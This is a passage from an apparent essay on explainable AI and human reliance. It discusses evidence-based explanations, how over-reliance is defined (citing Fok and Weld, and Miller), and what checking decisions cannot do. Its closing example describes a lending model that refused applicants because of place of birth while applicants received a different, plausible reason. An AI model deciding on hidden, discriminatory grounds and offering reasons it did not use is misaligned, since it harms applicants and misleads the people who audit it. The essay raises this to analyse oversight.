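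*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of participants opened every document when the evidence was on the same screen. In an earlier study that linked to websites instead, people clicked at least one link only 22–28% of the time. Participants in the 2026 study relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence, but this doesn't prove that the evidence made them more careful, since people who already doubted the advice may have been more likely to open it.

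Offering alternative answers without evidence seems less useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers did much better on questions where its first choice was right, but did not improve meaningfully on the 76 questions where it was wrong.

### When the cause still matters

Someone has to choose which quotations or paragraphs to show, and that choice can mislead people as easily as a choice among causes. Irons and colleagues' system, for example, searched for paragraphs whose wording resembled the AI's answer, so it might have missed a passage that contradicted the answer in different words. Giving people the whole source avoids this, but then they lose the time the AI was supposed to save.

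Checking a decision also requires knowledge. A patient may be unable to judge the evidence about a mark on her back, however clearly a system presents it. A faithful explanation of the model wouldn't help her judge it either, so she may do better to rely on a doctor or on the system's record of past accuracy.

The usual definition of over-reliance, following advice when it is wrong, seems too strict. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she follows the AI when it is wrong, the definition counts this as over-reliance, although following it was the sensible policy. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

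Neither of the 2023 papers claims that checking decisions can replace every other kind of explanation. Fok and Weld exclude debugging and auditing from their argument, and Miller keeps explainable AI for regulation and scientific discovery. If an officer at the lender whose model refused everyone born abroad checked the files one at a time, she would find that most of these applicants had no domestic credit history, which is a respectable reason to refuse them. She would approve of those refusals without learning that the model had based them on place of birth, and an applicant who asked why would be given a reason the model had not used.
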